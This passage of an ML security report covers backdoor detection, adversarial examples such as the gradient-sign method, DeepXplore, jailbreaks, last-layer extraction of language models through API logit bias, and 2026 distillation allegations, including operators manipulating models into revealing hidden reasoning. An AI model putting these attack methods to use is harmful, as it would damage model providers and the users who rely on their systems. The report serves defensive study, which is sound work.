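Defenders can also examine the finished model for a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compares how many examples an attacker needs to teach a model a trigger with how many a defender needs to learn to recognise it. Both were measured on a scale from 30 to 10,000 examples, with each step roughly three times the last. The typical numbers were the same or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. This is fairly encouraging, because an attacker cannot easily plant a trigger that the model can learn but a defender cannot. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and finding the first ones may be the hardest part.

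In *SilentCall*, a model that had seen more poisoned than harmless examples tended to misbehave even without the trigger, so a tester could catch it without knowing the trigger. An attacker who supplies only part of the training data often can't control the ratio of poisoned to harmless examples.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. This would work whatever the trigger was, although they did not measure how well. It suits an agent that has to run a conspicuous command to do harm, but it would not help the hospital, where the backdoor only makes the model report a scan as healthy, as it does for most patients.

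## Corner cases and the search for inputs that fail

Poisoned data make a model fail on inputs that an attacker has planned for. A model can also fail because its training set contained nothing like the input, as the hospital's model might with a patient whose organs are mirrored. Such corner cases are rare, so they do little harm when they turn up only by chance, but an attacker can search for them.

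### What testers and driving researchers mean by the term

In software testing, a corner case is usually a situation in which several conditions reach their permitted limits at once, such as a scan with the most slices and the smallest image size the program allows. A single value at its limit is an *edge case*, though many people use the terms interchangeably. A tester can work out corner cases from the specification, without any data, and the program may handle them correctly.

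No specification covers everything a vehicle can meet on a road. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) defines a corner case as an unpredictable relevant object in a relevant location. A deer that runs into the lane would fit this definition, but a deer in a distant field would not, because its location is not relevant. The definition leaves open what counts as relevant or unpredictable, and *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) noted that there was still no generally accepted definition.

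Other researchers sort corner cases into levels, from faulty pixels to whole traffic scenarios. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists reflect what people find difficult and ignore what the model has learned. One list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have automated driving systems that work only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues look at the training data instead. If x is what the sensors record and y is the correct label, the pair is a corner case when

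P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. They call a corner case *semantic* if a familiar-looking picture contains an unknown object, and *co-variate* if the whole picture looks unfamiliar but shows known things.

| Level | Example | Under the data-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Glare overexposes much of the image | Co-variate |
| Domain | Fog, or an unfamiliar region | Co-variate |
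| Object | An animal that no training image showed | Semantic |
| Scene | A familiar object in an unusual place | A corner case only if the model's answer depends on location |
| Scenario | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | Often not a corner case, because the training data may contain such scenes |

The pedestrian is in danger because the car cannot detect her in time. Better image recognition would not help, so the car has to slow down near parked cars.

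Under the data-based definition, fog is a corner case for a model trained only on clear-weather images, even if the model handles fog correctly. It stops being a corner case once the developer adds foggy images to the training data. As used here, the term covers only inputs that make the system fail.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, describe two road accidents secondhand. A Google self-driving car hit a bus because it expected the bus to give way and, under a rare set of conditions, the bus did not. A Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer that it failed to recognise as an obstacle because the trailer was white against a bright sky and stood high off the road. The Tesla accident fits the testers' sense of "corner case" quite well, since white trailers, bright skies and high trailers are all common and the failure apparently needed them together. Google's car seems to have misjudged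 what the bus would do, so more pictures of buses would probably not have helped. Pei and colleagues say that neither situation was in the companies' test sets, but they give no source.

### Why rarity does not stop an attacker

Suppose the hospital's model fails on one scan in a million. At 100 scans a day, the hospital would see a failure about once every 27 years.

An attacker with an account can send scans much faster. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of hitting a failure, the probability of finding at least one in n attempts is

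1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

For a million attempts this is about 63%, and for three million about 95%. At ten scans a second, a million attempts take about 28 hours. An attacker who finds a failing scan can submit it as often as he likes, so it no longer matters how rarely ordinary patients produce one like it.

The vendor can limit the number of queries, and should notice an account that sends ten scans a second all day. But a guided search needs far fewer attempts. If every answer let the attacker rule out half of the remaining candidates, 20 answers would be enough to single out one in a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Real answers are seldom that informative, but if the service returns a confidence score with each finding, the attacker can see whether his last change brought him closer to a failure.

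*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that attacks often require such details. It also advises developers to protect their own test results, since an attacker who obtains a list of known corner cases can skip much of the search.

Guidance matters even more when failures are rarer than one in a million. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves on exactly one input, a 32-bit number. A random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it, but anyone who can read the program will find the number in the code. A neural network has no such line of code, but its weights give an attacker another way to find failures.

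### Many small changes that add up

A very simple model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for an input x with n values is

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It might answer "tumour" if the score is above a certain limit. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε, an amount too small for anyone to notice. If he adds ηᵢ to the value xᵢ, the score changes by

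w · η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

He gets the most out of each term by changing the value by the full ε, upwards if the weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. The term is then ε|wᵢ|, so the largest possible increase in the score is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a linear model has 1,000 weights of size 0.1, an attacker who changes each input by ε = 0.01 in the direction that raises the score will raise it by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount.

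Suppose that a noisy scanner adds or subtracts 0.01 at random. Each term still has a size of 0.001, but about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The typical change in the score (its standard deviation) is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The noise would match the attacker's change only if all 1,000 signs came out right, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁰¹, so the hospital will never see this by chance. An attacker who knows the weights can choose all 1,000 signs correctly by looking at the signs of the weights.

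*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this explanation. The attacker's effect grows in proportion to n, the number of input values, while the effect of random noise grows only with √n, so the gap widens as images get larger. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 values. If all the weights had the same size, the attacker would change the score by 200 times as much as noise typically does.

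Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs are close to linear over short distances, because this makes them easier to train. For a small change η, the error L then grows by about η · ∇ₓL. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the error would rise with each pixel, so it takes the place of the weights in the calculation above. The most harmful small change gives the altered image

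x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x; w), y))

The *gradient-sign method*, a simple form of the attack that Papernot described, calculates the gradient only once and changes every pixel by the full ε.

The researchers tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The change to each pixel, ε, was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is visible but leaves the digits readable to people. A far smaller change, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, made another network, GoogLeNet, misclassify a photograph. These networks are long out of date, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models.

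They also tried *adversarial training*, which adds altered images to the training data and recalculates them as the weights change. In the digit experiment, this reduced the error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another, presumably because random noise almost never changes an image in a direction that causes errors.

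The 17.9% figure is for the kind of attack the network was trained on. A more thorough search may fool the network more often. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), for example, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. The repaired network also remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the altered images that fooled it.

### DeepXplore

A tester who makes tiny changes to a picture knows that the right answer stays the same. For larger changes, such as poor light or dirt on the lens, someone may have to check each picture by eye. Pei and colleagues avoided these manual checks in 2017 by comparing the answers of several models built for the same task, much as FUEL compares two ways of running one model.

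Their tool, DeepXplore, starts with an input that all the models place in the same class c. It picks one model j at random and changes the input to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

The sum covers all the models except j, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c. Raising the first part keeps the other models at their original answer, and the second part pushes model j away from it. The last part, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron (a single computing unit in a network) that no earlier test has activated. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims.

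DeepXplore follows the gradient of this expression until the models give different outputs. It also has rules that keep the inputs realistic. It may lighten or darken a picture evenly, cover one small rectangle, or add black specks that look like dirt. In tests of Android malware detectors, it may only add entries to the file that lists an app's components and permissions, so the app keeps working.

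The researchers included the last part because they wanted the tests to exercise as much of the network as possible. Recording which code runs helps as little here as it does in fuzzing, since ten random inputs ran all the code of every model they tried. They therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. With the threshold at 0.75, the same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of a model's neurons.

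DeepXplore tested 15 models, which recognised digits or objects, predicted steering angles from pictures of roads, or detected malicious files. From 2,000 starting inputs per model, it produced between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the models disagreed. Finding each one took about a second on a laptop. In one case, tested on pictures rather than in a car, a driving model chose to steer left on a road, but on a slightly darker copy of the same picture it chose to steer right, towards a guard rail.

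Like other comparisons of this kind, DeepXplore misses any mistake that all the models share, but the inputs on which they disagree can help improve a model. Pei and colleagues added 100 of these inputs to the training data of three digit recognisers, using the majority's answer as the label. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

The DeepXplore paper also describes using the tool to look for poisoned data. The researchers relabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, then used the tool to find 95.6% of the false labels. This method compares a model trained on the altered data with one trained on the clean data, and if the hospital's vendor had clean data to train on, it would have little need for the tool.

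### Does neuron coverage measure good testing?

The DeepXplore experiments already gave some reason for doubt. In three trials with digits, Pei and colleagues ran the tool with and without the part that tries to activate new neurons. Including it raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of failing inputs each time, in one trial from 871 to 776. They accepted this because the inputs became more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how far each altered picture was from its original, so simply changing the pictures more would also have raised the score.

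Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. To raise coverage, they added a term to two standard attacks, one of them PGD, that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons of each layer. They used the modified attacks to generate 2,095 sets of test images for eight models. If coverage measures the quality of testing, sets with higher coverage should contain more images that fool the model.

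Harel-Canada and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful adversarial attacks in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and a negative one in 33. In 44 of 64 comparisons, higher coverage went with less natural images. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search for tests, though they don't call it useless. Because they counted successful adversarial attacks, their result is weaker evidence about natural corner cases such as mirrored organs.

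Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In a small example network, the same input covers 67% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study by Yan and colleagues, who retrained models on inputs from a coverage-guided tool. The models did not consistently improve as coverage increased, and the tool was less effective than PGD.

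Researchers have proposed many other measures, including Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023, which needs no threshold. NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that adding tests can lower NLC. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a value of 100, but adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

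To keep its value from falling, NLC ignores any test that would lower it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The value is 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 run first and 100 if they run last. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the value by up to 10.42%. The original neuron coverage does not depend on the order, because a neuron stays covered once a test has activated it.

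### Are adversarial examples corner cases?

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe attacks through a model's inputs as finding and exploiting corner cases or misleading correlations. On this view, an adversarial example is a corner case that someone deliberately searched for. There are good reasons to accept this view. Image formats permit any combination of pixel values, but random noise practically never produces the harmful ones, and ordinary training sets do not contain them. Training on adversarial images also helps, much as training on foggy images helps a driving model.

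The term adversarial example comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong answer l, they looked for the smallest change r that satisfies

f(x + r) = l

while keeping all the pixel values within the permitted range. With changes that were hard to see, they made the image classifier AlexNet identify a series of randomly chosen photographs as an ostrich. They describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by random sampling around an image, which sounds very much like a description of corner cases.

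But they found such a pocket close to every image they tried, in every network they studied. Few patients have mirrored organs, but nearly every patient's scan may have an altered version that the model misreads. These failures also depend little on how damaged an image looks. In one experiment with digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel caused the model to misclassify every altered image. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet the model still classified about half of them correctly.

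The disagreement is about what "rare" means. Adversarial examples are a tiny fraction of the possible images around any one scan, but they exist around almost every scan. Mirrored patients are rare among patients, and the vendor can close that gap by collecting enough scans of them. More scans of ordinary patients would probably not remove the adversarial examples around them, because, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, these come from the way the network adds up many small effects.

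Szegedy and colleagues also found that many images that fooled one network fooled another trained on entirely different examples. A gap in one training set can't easily explain this. The finding also means that an attacker who doesn't know a model's weights may be able to prepare images on their own model. In one series of tests on digits, though, the share of images made for one network that fooled another ranged from 2% to 87%.

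Adversarial examples are therefore better treated as a separate type of failure, even though they fit most of the definition of a corner case. The boundary between the two is not sharp. DeepXplore followed a gradient to find the darker image on which the driving model steered towards the guard rail, but a passing cloud could have produced the same image.

### Jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a language model to do something its developer intended it to refuse, such as help with a crime. It differs from prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads.

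Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues group jailbreaks with attacks on image models. In both cases, the model has learned from a limited number of examples, and an attacker looks for an input that those examples did not prepare it for. But text has nothing quite like ε. A pixel can change by an invisible amount, whereas the smallest change to a sentence replaces or adds a character, which a reader can usually see. A jailbreak may also look nothing like an ordinary request. The argument for separating adversarial examples from corner cases is that adversarial examples lie close to nearly every input, and this argument is therefore weaker for jailbreaks.

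Suppose a model refuses a certain type of harmful request 99.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, a user who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. The model may refuse all of them for the same reason, and the developer can block an account after repeated refusals, but the user can also use each refusal to improve the next attempt. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers made and whether they could adapt them.

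Developers want to find such inputs before users do. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined whether coverage measures can help to test language models. They applied several measures, including NLC, to five models with the transformer design that most current language models use. If coverage is sensitive to errors, inputs that cause errors should raise it more than inputs with harmless noise. The difference was only 0.32%, which suggests that the measures mostly detect whether an input is new.

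Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It correctly reflected how varied the test inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations, and how well they represented different categories in 30. A developer could use it to spot a large test set made up of near-duplicates. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs slightly increased the number found. Ren and colleagues give the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another, and they doubt that such gains justify the extra computation for very large models. The models they considered include BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, so a commercial system would require far more computation.

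## Copying a model through its answers

In *model extraction*, a rival who buys an account at the hospital's AI service copies the service's model without exploiting any flaw. The weights never leave the vendor's server, but each answer contains a little information about the model, and enough answers can reveal much of what the vendor paid for.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes two possible aims in copying a model. A copy with high *accuracy* does the job about as well as the original, while one with high *fidelity* gives the same answers as the original on every input, mistakes included. The hospital vendor's rival needs only accuracy. Someone who wants to craft adversarial examples would prefer fidelity, because they can then search for failures on their own computer without sending the vendor suspicious queries. Recovering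 a model's parameters gives fidelity, while training a new model on the answers mostly gives accuracy.

### Solving for the weights of a small model

For a simple enough model, extraction is school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services that returned a confidence value with each answer. (An API is the interface through which a customer's program sends requests.) One of their targets was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and squeezes the total into a probability. With two inputs, the formula is

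p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Rearranging it gives a linear equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker chooses x₁ and x₂, and the service supplies p. Three unknowns remain, so three well-chosen queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.99 | w₁ ≈ 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.12 | −1.99 | w₂ ≈ −2 |

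The attacker can now predict, without paying for the query, that the service would answer 0.27 to (1, 1). The small errors come from rounding. An answer of 0.73 could have been rounded from anything between 0.725 and 0.735, which puts w₁ between 0.97 and 1.02. The services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned far more decimal places.

Copying a logistic regression with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. The researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a company that hosts models for customers, and then attacked them as outsiders. They copied two logistic regressions from Amazon, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. The copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested.

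BigML's models were decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input and have no weights to solve for. The confidence value labelled the path an input took through the tree. The attacker varied the inputs, and a different confidence value showed that the input had taken a different path. Copying the larger of the two trees took 4,013 queries. At BigML's prices, which started at between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 queries, that would cost roughly $0.40 to $20.

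The obvious defence is to return only the answer, such as "healthy", without the confidence value. An attacker then has to search for the inputs at which the answer flips. In the example above, the answer flips along the line x₁ = 2x₂, which reveals the ratio of the weights but not their size. Tramèr and colleagues found that such attacks still produced copies of a variety of models that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. The defence also deprives honest customers of useful information, since a radiologist would like to know whether the model is 51% or 99% sure of a tumour.

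### The last layer of a commercial language model

Later researchers extended exact extraction to deeper neural networks, but Carlini and colleagues explain that none of these methods works on a commercial language model. Such models are far larger, contain components the methods can't handle, and accept only whole tokens, so an attacker can't make the tiny input changes the methods rely on. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues instead recovered a single layer, starting from the output end.

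At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the hidden vector has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

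Suppose h is 2, there are four tokens, and W turns the hidden vector (a, b) into the scores (a, b, a + b, a − b). The hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give the scores (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other output is a weighted sum of these two. For example, (2, 3) gives (2, 3, 5, −1), which equals 2 · (1, 0, 1, 1) + 3 · (0, 1, 1, −1). However many outputs an outsider collects, no more than two will be independent. From the number of independent outputs, called the *rank*, the outsider can learn the width h of a layer they have never seen.

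With a real model, the attacker needs slightly more than h outputs. Rounding blurs the result, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose true width h is 2,048, they estimated 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, they estimated 757 and found that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

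The same calculation recovers W itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. If a developer rewrote the hidden vectors in different coordinates and adjusted W to match, the model would produce the same scores, so no number of queries could tell the two versions apart. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows how to reduce this uncertainty to a rotation or reflection. The model's last normalisation step places all hidden vectors on a sphere, so the scores lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting the ellipsoid's shape removes the other possibilities. The paper also shows that the scores can indicate a bottleneck one layer further down, but this does not recover that layer's weights.

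Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned a score for every token. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers raised the scores of a few tokens at a time to push them into the top five, then subtracted the known adjustment to piece together the full list.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the whole last layer of its models ada, for $4, and babbage, for $12. This revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never published. Measuring the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed both widths and asked the researchers to keep them secret. The researchers did not extract the whole last layer of either version, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

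One layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 2% of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extract deeper ones, because the calculations there are not linear. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't describe these changes in detail, but they suggest forbidding customers to adjust scores and see probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. A developer could also add fake dimensions filled with noise, so that an attacker measures the wrong width.

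### Distillation

A rival who only wants a working product can ignore the weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A rival of the hospital's vendor can use the vendor's answers as labels and minimise

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; v), f(xᵢ; w))

Here w stands for the vendor's weights, which the rival never sees, and v for the copy's weights. If the copy has a different architecture, its function f also differs. The rival needs scans but doesn't need radiologists to label them, because the vendor's model provides the labels. The copy may also learn mistakes from those labels, such as treating a portable machine's markings as a sign of pneumonia.

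With language models, the student learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token. The teacher can also supply other material, such as practice tasks or grades for the student's attempts. The most valuable material is usually the *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, because it shows how to reach it. Developers therefore often hide the chain of thought or show customers only a summary.

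Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this authorised distillation, a term it also uses for distillation under a permissive licence. It contrasts this with "adversarial" distillation, though the two use the same training method and differ only in permission.

### The allegations of 2026

Three American companies accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. The most detailed accusations came from Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*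 (2026) accused seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
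| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and, in some cases, observations from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is plausible, but it comes from logs that only Anthropic can inspect. The figures also count requests, not training examples. Most of Zhipu's requests, for instance, had Claude clean up text that Zhipu had already collected.

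Some of the September claims go beyond distillation. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, those customers' passwords and company documents went to a foreign competitor without their knowledge.

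US government agencies took up the accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and consider it likely that the Chinese government knew. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

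Just Security reports that OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had begun by early July and targeted its models' hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

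Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* quotes a Google report from early 2026 that describes a wider range of culprits, with frequent extraction attempts by researchers and by private companies all over the world. In a second report, in September, Google said that some campaigns exceeded 100 million prompts.

The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies named in February had replied to Anthropic's accusation or to journalists by publication, and Anthropic's September report includes no replies. IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, the Chinese government warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to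 constrain Chinese models.

A newer accusation, with weaker evidence, is that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. IBTimes UK repeats this claim from a report by the news site The Information, which cites anonymous sources. None of the three companies had confirmed it, and nobody has published account records or training data that would settle it. Similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other.

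### Is it theft?

Google's report calls distillation attacks a method of intellectual property theft, but the companies' legal complaint is narrower. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all found a breach of their terms of service, "a contractual violation". OpenAI's agreement, for example, generally prohibits customers from using model outputs to develop competing models.

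Copyright is poorly suited to preventing this kind of copying. In the United States, it generally protects only works with a human author, so text that a model wrote on its own may belong to nobody. Even where copyright applies, it protects the wording of an answer, not the ability to produce it. Trade secret law may be better suited, at least for hidden reasoning, which a company tries to conceal. But it generally allows people to study a product they have lawfully obtained, so a case might depend on whether the copyist got access by deception.

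A contract mainly binds those who agreed to it. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that buys such records may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, and the users whose conversations the vendors sold may have more reason to complain than Anthropic does. Caixin Global (2026) quotes a Chinese specialist in intellectual property who thinks American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

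The accusers also trained their own models on books, articles and web pages, often without asking the people who wrote them. A common defence is that a model learns general patterns from a text and doesn't take the text away from anyone. If this defence is valid, it also applies to a student model that learns from Claude's answers, but it doesn't justify using false identities or breaking agreements. The two cases differ here because most authors never had a contract with an AI company, though they could reply that they had no chance to set any terms.

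Anthropic says that the resellers who supply Chinese companies with access use stolen credit cards and access keys. "Theft" is accurate for that conduct, and its victims are the owners of the cards and keys. "Breach of contract" is the better-supported description of the copying itself, but even that rests on the companies' own findings, because no court has ruled on these allegations.

Distillation is also hard to classify as IP leakage, which this report defines as requiring the loss of a *confidential* asset. Extracting a model's hidden reasoning fits the definition. Copying its ordinary answers is a less clear case, because the company sold those answers to a customer and the weights stay secret. But the weights lose some of their value when a competitor can offer similar abilities for less.

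### How much a student learns

How serious this is depends on how much ability a student model gains from a teacher's answers. Anthropic reports that distillation brought significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected, but it gives no figures. It also has a stake in the question, because it supports US export controls on advanced chips and argues that distillation accounts for a significant part of the progress that others cite as proof that the controls don't work.

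OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment in which two student models started from the same pretrained model and learned programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks from the same teacher. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computing tested, and did worse with less. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit how much someone gains by copying a model. The results support this only weakly. They also can't show how much distillation adds compared with having no teacher, because both students had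 one.

Distilled text probably can't replace pretraining, because there is too little of it. The US agencies speak of billions of tokens, while Souly and colleagues trained even their 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by commercial standards, on about 260 billion. A company that distils Claude must therefore still pretrain a capable model of its own and use the answers in later stages of training, where they may help more than their number suggests. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that a model fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder examples and improves faster.

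Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that copying transfers a model's abilities without its restrictions. The copy may learn to find software flaws from thousands of harmless programming answers, and its owner may never train it to refuse an attacker. This would be a danger even if copying a model's answers were legal.

### Limits, watermarks and account checks

A limit on the number of queries does little to protect a small model, because 1,485 queries look like a week of ordinary use. Distillation is hard to stop this way because the copyist can spread requests across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 each. That is about one request every 100 seconds, a rate that a programmer's automated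 assistant could easily reach.

The provider can instead make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, and the US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The second measure risks causing unexpected behaviour for honest customers. A vendor that wrongly suspected a hospital would deliberately give it slightly worse findings, with no error message.

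A *watermark* might help to prove copying, though it does not prevent it. Suppose a language model secretly draws 55% of its tokens from one half of its vocabulary instead of 50%. In 10,000 tokens, chance alone would give about 5,000 from that half, with a typical deviation of 50. A count of 5,500 is ten typical deviations above 5,000, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A student model trained on such text may pick up the same preference. But the preference would weaken if the copyist reworded the answers or mixed them with other data, and it would not identify who had collected them. Anthropic's attributions rest on account and network data. The hospital's scan reader has even less room for a watermark than a language model, since its answers consist of a finding and a number. Planting a few deliberately wrong answers, which the vendor could later recognise in a copy, is not an option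 in a medical product.

Providers check accounts to keep copyists out, but these checks are hard to enforce because resellers create new accounts as fast as providers close old ones. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed the nearly 5,000 accounts in one of Alibaba's alleged pools, the traffic moved to another pool.

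Both companies report better results since then from detecting and blocking suspicious requests. Anthropic claims to have cut distillation by 90% to 99%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, and says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. The share of attacks that recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the share fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

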